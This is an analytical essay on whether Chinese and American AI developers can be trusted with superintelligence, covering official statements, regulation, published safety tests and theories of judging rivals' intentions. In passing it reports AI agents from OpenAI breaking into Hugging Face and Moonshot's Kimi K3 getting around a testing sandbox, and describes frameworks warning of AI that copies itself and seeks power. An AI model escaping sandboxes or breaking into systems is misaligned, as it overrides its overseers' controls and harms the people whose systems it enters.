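Under Tomás B.'s question about Chinese and American AI, Erich Grunewald gave two reasons to expect more care in the United States. The first was transparency: China censors its press, so the world might not hear about reckless decisions or early accidents that should serve as warnings. He mentioned the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. He acknowledged that America had kept the Manhattan Project secret, but thought that was too long ago to matter much. The second was that American voters, courts, journalists and non-profit groups can put pressure on a company or a government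 project, and might stop someone who tried to seize power with an early AGI.

Another commenter, ProgramCrafter, objected that top laboratories publish little in any country, conceding only that they were "equally opaque". OpenAI's and METR's reports on the July incident are evidence against this, because outsiders could learn a good deal from them. But a race could remove much of America's advantage in openness. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing government to develop superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input. American openness is therefore a better reason to want America to lead under present conditions than to start a new Manhattan Project.

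Checks on power, such as courts and newspapers, have a similar weakness. A commenter called sanyer argued that whoever controlled a superintelligence could override them. These checks would probably be most useful earlier, while the AI was still too weak to help anyone defy them.

Wagner, who had also answered the argument about sharing the wealth, thought that people turned too quickly to comparing national leaders. Before asking what leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence, he wanted to know whether a country's laboratories seemed likely to produce one. He looked for signs of a safety community:

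- government institutes and independent organisations that study AI risk
- prominent scientists who warn about it in public
- detailed safety plans from the laboratories
- employees who resign or protest when they think their employer is careless

He found plenty of these in the United States, although he thought the situation there was far from satisfactory, and he doubted that China had nearly as many. Mitchell Porter replied by quoting a 2024 report that identified 11 key Chinese research groups working on the safety of advanced AI.

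Wagner treats the resignations as evidence that people inside American companies care enough about safety to leave, while Tegmark treats them as evidence that the companies neglect safety, because many of those who left said so. Both could be right, since a country whose most careful researchers keep quitting may have an excellent safety community even though its laboratories are careless.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of Wagner's points without changing their view, because a developer's care improves the odds only if somebody knows, or could soon learn, what a careful developer should do. In 1700, a careful surgeon was much better than a careless one but still could not have transplanted a heart.

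### What a longer lead would buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of it for extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. A developer one month ahead of its rival could not stop for half a year without losing its lead, but one two years ahead could. On this view, keeping China behind makes everyone safer, including people in China, even if Chinese developers are as well-meaning as American ones.

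How much a lead helps depends on how long the remaining safety work would take. If safety is as small a burden as *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that current proposals would be, almost any developer could bear it. If alignment needs thirty more years of research, a lead of one or two years won't help much. A lead could decide the outcome if the work falls between these extremes, for instance if it takes nine months and the nearest rival is a year behind. Grunewald added that people seldom face a choice between American and Chinese AGI. The more realistic choice is between China reaching AGI three to six months after the United States and six to twelve months after, so the stakes of most policies are smaller than talk of winning implies.

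It also matters how a country gets its lead. If American developers hurried to finish in 2029 instead of 2030 and then paused for a year, they would gain no extra time before superintelligence arrived. They could study a more capable system during the pause, which may be useful, but only after rushing to build it. Slowing the rival down would create a lead without the rush, although the rival would probably see it as a hostile act.

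Rendall and his co-authors doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. It depends on China not attacking before the United States finishes, and on Washington then being able to intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. It also depends on the American government wanting to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. Katzke and Futerman add that China might refrain from attacking an American project if it thought it had a good chance of winning the race, but the race would then be close, leaving no spare time for safety.

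A government that races because it thinks defeat is intolerable may also find it hard to stop just before it wins. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who could not accept falling behind might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control. The case for a lead therefore depends on the leader being patient, which is harder when it fears a malevolent rival.

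The leader could also share some of what its lead produced. Rendall and his co-authors argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has an interest in sharing solutions to alignment. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Even without trusting the Soviet government, the United States could prefer that nobody else be able to fire Soviet missiles.

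The comparison is imperfect, because a Soviet missile could destroy an American city with or without the lock. A superintelligence nobody can control is of little use to a conqueror, so a method of controlling it would make it safer for him to use and more dangerous to everyone else. Whether to share that method with a hostile Chinese government depends on whether one fears an AI that the government can't control more than one that it can.

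## What Chinese developers and officials say and do about human survival

Most of the arguments so far rely on outsiders' guesses about what people in China want. Chinese officials and the heads of Chinese AI companies have also spoken for themselves, and outsiders can check some of what they do. A diplomat's statement to foreigners that people must stay in control of AI is weak evidence, because it earns goodwill without requiring any sacrifice. The same warning in a journal for Communist Party officials is more informative, because those officials may act on it. Actions that do require a sacrifice, such as delaying a product to test it, are better evidence than either.

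### The *Qiushi* essay on human survival

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the journal in which the Party explains its thinking to its own members, published an essay on how countries should govern AI together. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, first describes faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms whose mistakes could escalate a conflict. Qing finds it "more alarming" that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival.

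*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. English-speaking researchers use "intelligence explosion" for a runaway process in which AI builds better AI, but some Chinese readers take Qing's phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as a burst of intelligence. Some may also read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

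Eleven days later *Qiushi*'s website ran an excerpt from the essay that included the passage in full, so the editors evidently did not regret it. The website had already published a commentary on a similar worry in July, before the November essay brought it into the journal itself. In that commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, which followed a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Zhong Yan (2026) explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that covers the planet in paperclips. Zhong also cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the chance of AI escaping control completely is 10–20%.

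Qing's proposals are much milder than the warning. In the essay, Qing asks governments to keep AI under human control, draw red lines and build systems for monitoring and emergency response, but also to leave industry room to experiment. The essay contains no proposal to slow AI development. Because a broad agreement is unlikely soon, Qing suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Agreements on these subjects would not help with an AI that had escaped control. Only one sentence of the long essay is about human survival, and Qing gives more attention to export controls and poor countries' lack of computing power.

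The warning is also useful to Beijing, because Zhong presented the Hugging Face incident as a result of America's market-led approach and its lack of attention to safety. *Qiushi* therefore had a reason to print the warning even if nobody there was worried, though the fear may still be sincere. Its publication probably shows only that Party members can now discuss human extinction from AI as a respectable subject, which makes a future policy easier to propose.

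### What the security minister fears

Two months before the *Qiushi* essay, Chen Yixin wrote about AI for a Chinese official magazine. Chen is the minister of state security, which puts him in charge of China's main civilian intelligence agency. The financial site JRJ summarised the six risks he described in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

1. Hostile forces use faked videos, AI-written rumours and automated accounts against China's political system and ideology.
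2. AI automates hacking. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies collect more secrets, and Chinese users leak data to foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use it to hold back everyone else's technology.
5. Opaque algorithms, corrupted data and outdated laws make society harder to govern.
6. AI changes how countries fight wars.

The list does not include AI that escapes human control. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, pointed out that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Two officially approved essays published within ten weeks therefore gave quite different accounts of what is most alarming about AI.

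Chen's list supports a common objection, that Chinese talk of "AI safety" doesn't necessarily show concern for humanity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for risks ranging from a chatbot that insults the Party to a machine that kills everyone. A ministry could therefore work on AI *anquan* for years without thinking about misaligned superintelligence. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that important parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Censors would consider a model safer if it refused to discuss the 1989 protests, but that refusal doesn't make the model less likely to resist being switched off.

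Some of the list reflects Chen's job. An American intelligence chief would probably also start with foreign enemies, though not with threats to the ruling party's ideology. The two kinds of safety also overlap more than critics sometimes allow, because a party that worries about what citizens read on their phones is unlikely to want an AI that nobody can control. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh argues that both governments have reasons to want stronger controls.

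Chen's concerns stop overlapping with those of people who fear permanent Party rule once the AI obeys. A superintelligence that did whatever the Party leadership wanted would satisfy Chen on nearly every point, and it is exactly what those people fear. Elsewhere in the essay, Chen says that AI must consider "the well-being of all humanity" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chen presents this as one of Xi Jinping's principles and lists it after AI's strategic importance and the policy for developing it. The phrase shows what Chinese officials think they ought to say, but it contains little that any government would reject.

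### What officials tell foreigners

Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He used similar words with Trump in September. The phrase does not specify which humans should have control.

Hinton told the comedian Jon Stewart in October 2025 that he had talked in China with a member of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. The man had trained as an engineer, and Hinton thought he understood the danger of AI taking over better than American politicians did. This is encouraging, because an official who understands the danger is better placed to act on it. But the account is Hinton's memory of one conversation, and the official knew what Hinton believed. It is also better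 evidence of what the official understood than of what he would give up to reduce the danger.

Beijing was less accommodating when acting on the danger might have required sacrifices. In September 2026, Amodei and other American AI leaders called for slower development at the frontier. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That month China also released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in both Chinese and English. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), the framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control.

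A government can believe that AI might escape control and still suspect that an American proposal to slow down is meant to keep China in second place. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which suggests that many of them think ordinary regulation can handle the danger. Someone who believes this can care a great deal about human survival and see no reason to stop developing AI.

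### What laboratory leaders want to build

It is now hard to maintain, as American analysts used to, that Chinese companies want useful products and have little interest in AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson mentions. Liang did not expect the public to hear this, so it is better evidence than a keynote speech, although founders exaggerate to investors too. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, lists its goals as AGI and globalisation.

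Several laboratory leaders also speak openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie considers it a critical path to AGI. He also said it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Like the heads of several American laboratories, Tang describes the dangers of technology he is working to develop.

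The same post gives its author's impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, their leaders expect machines that can do people's jobs and don't think much about machines that could overpower everyone. Alibaba is an exception. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 that the final goal after AGI was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. He presented this mainly as a reason to invest in cloud computing.

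Chinese researchers often expect a slower route to AGI than Americans do. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that many of them think human-level intelligence will need experience of the physical world through robots, while Americans tend to imagine software improving itself very quickly. She connects this difference to each country's resources, since China makes robots but is short of chips, while the United States has plenty of chips. A laboratory head who expects decades of gradual progress through factories and warehouses has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, so we couldn't infer from his calm whether he cares if people survive.

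None of these men has said publicly whether he would accept a future without people, perhaps because no interviewer has asked. They describe their aims as capabilities: AGI, self-training, and superintelligence. Nearly all of them probably take human survival for granted, but this presumption is based on how most people think, and the men's speeches add no evidence for it.

### Whether caution is cheap for a country that is behind

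Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, gave a possible reason why Chinese companies worry less when he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the type of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". According to Thorbecke, who quotes him, Xu also acknowledged the need for balance. She thinks speeding up is the wrong answer for both countries.

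A sceptic could use Xu's remark to argue that China's warnings are weak evidence of how it would behave in the lead. On this view, a country in second place can praise caution without giving anything up, because it doesn't yet have the systems that would force it to choose between caution and winning. There is a partial precedent in the United States, where several developers talked most about safety when they were small.

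The objection is sound up to a point, but it implies that China would welcome a general slowdown, because the country behind gains most when the leader stops. Beijing instead opposed one in September. Perhaps it feared that the agreement would also stop China from catching up, or perhaps it did not take the danger seriously enough to bargain over it. In either case, China's leaders chose to continue developing AI when they could have used fear of extinction to press the leading country to stop.

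China's distance from the frontier also limits how much its developers can learn about the danger from experience. A company whose agents can't yet break into another company's computers will not have an accident like OpenAI's, but some Chinese models are getting close to that ability. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang, that warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". If Xu is right that developers have to feel the risks before they respond, Chinese companies may soon have reason to respond.

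### Rules about losing control

Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control before *Qiushi* did. In September 2024, the first AI safety framework, which the Cyberspace Administration of China supervised, described a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and included a principle of "preventing loss of control". According to the Straits Times, an expert interpretation on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival and development. These documents are better evidence than a speech at the United Nations because they address Chinese companies. But the frameworks are mostly advisory, and companies can ignore much of them without breaking the law.

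Joint guidelines on AI agents set more specific rules in May 2026. They require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and say that users should keep the final decision. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Officials also plan eight technical standards for agents, six of them within a year or two. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the plan mainly addresses data leaks, misuse of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help a little against the danger to human survival.

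Courts may give developers a financial reason to be careful. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that holds providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that as systems become more autonomous, their developers and providers owe a greater duty of care compared with users. This helps people who can still go to court after an agent harms them, so it would matter most for small accidents.

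China's strictest requirements for AI developers address public opinion rather than human survival. Since August 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The chatbot's output must uphold "core socialist values". The rules exempt AI that a developer doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a very powerful model for its own research without going through this process. Loss of control could easily begin before any launch, when a company uses its best model to help build the next one.

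Chinese officials also put near-term harms ahead of loss of control. In July 2026, Chinese authorities were building a safety benchmark for AI models that covered data leaks and hallucinations, as Richard Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. That ranking is reasonable if the forecast is right, but if an intelligence explosion came early, China would have prepared mainly for the wrong problems.

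### Published tests and research

Test results are some of the best evidence about developers, because testing takes time and publishing the results can embarrass a company. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by the time of launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the figures:

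| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The percentages may make Chinese developers look worse than they are. The 857 models that the nine companies released in five years must include many small models and minor variants that nobody would expect a company to test separately. Companies may also have run tests in private. A fairer count would cover only each company's strongest models and apply the same method to American developers. Even so, the nine companies together had a result available at launch only nine times. A regulator or customer who wanted to know before launch whether a Chinese model was dangerous would nearly always have had to take the company's word for it.

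The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, invites companies to register for safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a lower priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It is to China's credit that a state-affiliated body published this result about the country's own industry.

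Safety policies are less common among the companies than among researchers. In 2024 Zhipu signed the commitments that leading developers made at an AI summit in Seoul, including one to define when a risk would be too severe to accept. In 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework with "red lines" for dangerous abilities such as self-replication and deception. The laboratory is an important research centre, but it is not one of the firms racing to release the best model.

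The monthly number of Chinese technical papers on the safety of frontier AI almost quadrupled in about two years. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia, counted nearly 15 a month. Concordia's count was around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). This growth weakens Wagner's suspicion that China has few people working on the problem, although the counts don't measure the quality of the papers.

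But most of the research groups are at universities, and academics who study deceptive models have no authority to postpone a launch at a company such as DeepSeek. Companies that expect to borrow American safety methods also have less reason to fund their own. Thorbecke, the columnist who quoted Xu, thinks this is changing, and wrote in December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

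### How far the Party can direct a private laboratory

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba are companies, not government departments. Their founders chose their own goals and compete fiercely for staff, chips and customers. But the Party has ways to direct them that no American president has so far had. A 2017 law obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work. Companies with three or more Party members are supposed to have a Party branch. Founders also remember what happened to Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma started. Regulators stopped its share sale in November 2020, two days before trading was to begin and shortly after Ma had criticised them in a speech.

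When the Pentagon shut Anthropic out, the company could at least sue. A Chinese company in the same position could try to delay or claim technical difficulties, but it could not expect a judge to rule that the Party had retaliated unlawfully. It would also be unlikely to publish its objections. China Media Project argues that the Party's aim of using AI to build national strength creates "serious constraints" on companies and scientists. A Chinese developer's private values are therefore a weaker guide than an American's to how the state would use a powerful system.

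The Party's power has practical limits. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. China also has nearly 1,000 large language models, by a Bloomberg Intelligence count that Thorbecke cites, and no ministry can closely follow what happens inside each one. Officials depend on the engineers to tell them what a model can do, which gives the engineers some influence over decisions about safety.

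China's leaders could use the same power to make AI safer. They already require checks on political content, so they could fairly easily require every major laboratory to publish tests for loss of control before a launch. They haven't done so, which makes the 3.6% figure evidence about the government as well as the companies. China's leaders insist on what they consider urgent, and so far they have considered the political reliability of chatbots more urgent than these tests. They may have private arrangements with the top laboratories, but a country that wanted to reassure its rivals would have good reason to mention them.

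### What censorship hides, and what nobody has asked

Bequelin (2026) writes in *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and AI, that Chinese citizens have gained a great deal of personal freedom since the 1970s, but the authorities still control the media, universities and online speech, and stop people from organising independently. Silence in China is therefore poor evidence of agreement. If Chinese engineers protest less than American ones, they may be satisfied or afraid.

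Chinese censorship allows public argument about whether AI will escape control. Zhong's commentary set Hinton's estimate beside the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. AI Safety in China reported that Yoshua Bengio and leading Chinese scholars discussed recursive self-improvement and the release of open models at a forum Concordia held in Shanghai in July 2026. But a Chinese scholar can't safely ask whether the Party ought to have a superintelligence at all. Published Chinese opinion is therefore a fair guide to how seriously people take accidents, but it is almost no help in judging whether they trust their own rulers with superintelligence.

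An anonymous survey could avoid some of these problems, but there doesn't seem to be a representative one of Chinese AI researchers' views on human survival. The survey on eternal punishment covered ordinary internet users, not developers. The nearest substitute is Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which tracks three scientists' public remarks over several years. It describes their views on both present and future dangers as broadly reasonable but sometimes vague on details, as though they had seldom been challenged. Three prominent people who chose to speak can't represent the thousands of engineers who build the models.

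A survey of Chinese developers would get candid answers only if respondents believed that nobody could identify them. Almost all would say that they wanted humanity to survive, so it would be more useful to ask how large a risk of extinction they would accept to build advanced AI a year before the Americans, and whether their managers would accept more. Nobody has published answers to those questions from a representative sample of American developers either.

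### Which of the four claims the evidence supports

The claim that Chinese developers and officials want humanity to survive is the best supported claim about their values, and the evidence goes beyond the general presumption that people want to live. Regulators have described power-seeking AI in successive frameworks since 2024, and the Party's journal has now used the phrase "human survival". No Chinese official or laboratory leader appears to have said that extinction would be acceptable. It remains unclear how highly they rank survival when it conflicts with growth, political control or catching up with the United States.

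There is some evidence that Chinese developers and officials care about outsiders, but nearly all of it is mixed with self-interest. Qing wants to give developing countries computing power and training so that AI does not create a new historical injustice, and presents the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026, as an answer to their appeals. China would also gain influence and customers. Chinese laboratories let anyone download many of their best models, which has already helped foreigners. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after finding more restricted American models less useful. But sharing a product with Brazil or Nigeria in a competitive market is different from sharing power with them after winning, and no Chinese policy yet shows what the Party would do for foreigners who had nothing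 to offer it.

There is almost no evidence on whether Chinese goals would look good after careful thought. Qing proposes to shape AI's values with "the common values of all humanity", a favourite phrase of Xi's, and contrasts the West's emphasis on individual rights with a balance between the individual and the public interest. Many thoughtful people outside China would accept some version of that balance, but the essay offers no way to find out what humanity's common values are, or to correct the Party if it has misunderstood them.

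Most of the evidence concerns how careful Chinese developers and officials are, and it is mixed. University researchers are publishing far more on safety, and regulators have begun to write rules for agents. The companies, which make the most important decisions, have published very little evidence that they test their models before release. A foreign government worried mainly about an AI accident in China would learn more from the next few launches by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu than from another essay in *Qiushi*, especially if one of these companies held back a model it could have sold.

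## Judging a rival's intentions when they cannot be observed

A foreign government has to decide now how much to fear Chinese AI developers and officials, without a full account of what they want. The Chinese government has to make the same decision about American developers. Intelligence analysts and political scientists studied this problem for decades before AI, mostly with regard to the Soviet Union. They know a good deal about how people misjudge a rival's intentions, but they still disagree about whether anyone can judge them reliably.

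### Multiplying capability by intention

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer described a perceived threat as a rival's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated hostile intent. A rival that scores zero on either is therefore no threat, which is why French missiles don't worry Washington. If both are scored from 0 to 1, a strong rival with a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.1 scores 0.09, while a much weaker one with a capability of 0.3 and an intent of 0.8 scores 0.24 and deserves more attention.

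Cautious planners often skip half of this calculation and assume that every rival is hostile. They reason that a new leader can change a country's intentions overnight, whereas an army takes years to build. But this reduces threat assessment to a count of chips and data centres, so any Chinese progress raises the assessed threat, whatever China intends to do with it. The rule also suits AI less well than armies, because if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, capability could change within months too, and counting it would no longer give much warning.

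Strength may also affect what a rival dares to do. In 2025 David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argued, from some 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, that China's aims were limited and had long stayed the same. In a letter to the journal *International Security*, excerpted by ChinaMed (2026), critics replied that even if Beijing's goals are unchanged, its tolerance for risk has risen along with its capabilities, citing clashes with its neighbours. An accurate estimate of Chinese intentions made while China is behind in AI could therefore go out of date once China catches up.

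### Assuming that the rival thinks as the analyst does

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the Central Intelligence Agency, warned analysts against mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that a rival thinks as they do. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) gives an example from 1977, when American intelligence found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy on which it could usefully drop a bomb. They relied on what they would want in its government's place, without knowing how that government saw its own position. South Africa later admitted that it had built six bombs.

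Mirror-imaging can make a rival look better or worse than it is. An American who fears extinction may hear a Chinese minister call for AI safety and assume the minister shares that fear. According to a columnist in The Straits Times, Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. An American official who would use superintelligence to disarm China may likewise assume that Beijing would do the same to America. The argument that Chinese engineers want to live also relies on mirror-imaging, but the assumption is fairly safe because the wish to live varies much less between countries than political aims do.

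Chinese observers make the same mistake about Americans. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zhang (2026) recalls telling a Chinese attendee at a machine learning conference in Seoul that Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he sincerely prefers democracy. The man, who had worked around AI for years, was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else behind it. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American executives do. This often works, but it doesn't explain executives who mean what they say.

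### Reading every act as proof of bad faith

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, made the opposite mistake. The political scientist Ole Holsti coded more than 3,000 statements about the Soviet Union from 434 of Dulles's speeches, press conferences and other documents. Dulles's view of how hostile the Soviets were varied over time, but his low opinion of them hardly changed. When they became friendlier, he attributed this to weakness or failure. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, for example, Dulles suggested that it needed the men in industry and agriculture, and told reporters that he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs.

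If an observer treats a rival's aggression as proof of hostility and its restraint as proof of weakness, nothing the rival does can count in its favour. Holsti called this the "inherent bad faith" model. Dulles may have been right about the Soviet Union in 1956, since its economy did need workers and its troops crushed the Hungarian uprising that autumn, but his method would have led him to the same conclusion if he had been wrong.

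An analyst who distrusts Chinese AI developers can easily read anything they do as evidence of bad intentions. The analyst can dismiss Chinese warnings about AI as propaganda and take Chinese silence as recklessness, or assume that companies give their models away to gain influence and keep them private to hide something. A Chinese analyst can do the same with Anthropic. One safeguard is to write down in advance what a sincere rival and an insincere one would each do, and then compare those predictions with what the rival does.

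### The security dilemma

Two peaceful states can still come to fear each other. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in the 1970s how this happens. Suppose one state is unsure of its neighbour and builds weapons in case of attack. The neighbour sees the weapons but not the fear behind them, so it builds weapons too. The first state knows it meant no harm and assumes this is obvious, so it takes the neighbour's response as a sign of aggression and builds more. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe.

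Jervis did not conclude that states should always reassure each other. Reassurance could have calmed two frightened states, but it would only have encouraged Hitler. A government has to choose between firmness and reassurance before it knows which kind of rival it has.

He argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI is less like a fortress, which cannot invade anybody, than like a tank, which can serve either purpose. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help its owner repair its own systems or break into someone else's. Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China publicly promotes open AI but privately fears Mythos, a closed American model it cannot access. Even if Anthropic truthfully said that it wanted Mythos for defence, a Chinese official could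 not verify this. Giving the official access might be reassuring, but it would also give China the means to attack.

### Whether anyone can know a state's intentions

*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows its intentions. China's repression at home need not mean aggression abroad, and its restraint may only reflect weakness. A gesture big enough to prove benign intentions would usually leave a state open to attack, so prudent governments seldom make one, and even a sincere leader cannot guarantee what a successor will intend.

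Sebastian Rosato belongs to the realist school, which holds that states compete because no higher authority protects them. On this basis, his policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* argues that neither country can be confident that the other is peaceful, so each strengthens its forces and alliances, which frightens the other further. In a later book, Rosato examined pairs of great powers that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He concluded that they had mistrusted each other and kept competing for advantage.

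Andrew Kydd, who uses game theory to study trust between states, thinks governments can learn enough about a rival's intentions from costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take. His main case is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let American inspectors into Soviet bases. The next year he announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A leader planning to conquer Western Europe would have been very unlikely to give up Poland and East Germany first. Kydd was also one of four scholars who replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015).

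Much of this disagreement is about how confident a government needs to be about a rival's intentions. Western governments trusted Gorbachev enough to cut their armies, which Kydd can cite as evidence for his view, but they kept NATO in case they were wrong, which Rosato can cite for his.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, another political scientist, studied how officials had judged their rivals. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she compared British assessments of Nazi Germany with American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She found that leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies relied on what they could count, chiefly weapons. Both often gave costly signals less weight than they should have under Kydd's theory. Her cases suggest that people can learn about intentions, though not reliably. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped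 him see that Soviet policy had changed. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrongly believed after his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 that Hitler would keep his word. Hinton's good opinion of the Politburo member he met is also evidence from a personal impression.

Rosato's point about successors is especially strong for AI. The engineers who build a superintelligence may not control it a year later, so a correct judgement of them could soon stop being useful.

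### How much one act should change an estimate

Heuer compared weak evidence to a fever. A doctor can tell from a fever that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps to identify the disease because so many diseases cause one. Likewise, an analyst learns little from a rival's conduct if sincere and insincere states would both behave that way.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much difference this makes. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a rival sincerely wants to develop AI safely. The rival then issues a statement about safety, which 80% of sincere states and 60% of insincere ones would do. The chance that it is sincere becomes

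(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57%.

Suppose the rival instead admits foreign inspectors to its laboratories, and that 50% of sincere states would do this but only 5% of insincere ones. The same formula then gives a probability of 0.25 / 0.275, or about 91%, that the rival is sincere.

| What the rival may do | Sincere states that would | Insincere states that would | Chance it is sincere if it does | Chance it is sincere if it doesn't |
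|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a safety statement | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Admit inspectors | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

Admitting inspectors is stronger evidence of sincerity than issuing a statement, even though a sincere state is less likely to do it. Sincere states are 10 times as likely as insincere ones to admit inspectors, but only a third more likely to issue a statement. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because half of the sincere states would refuse too, perhaps to protect military or commercial secrets.

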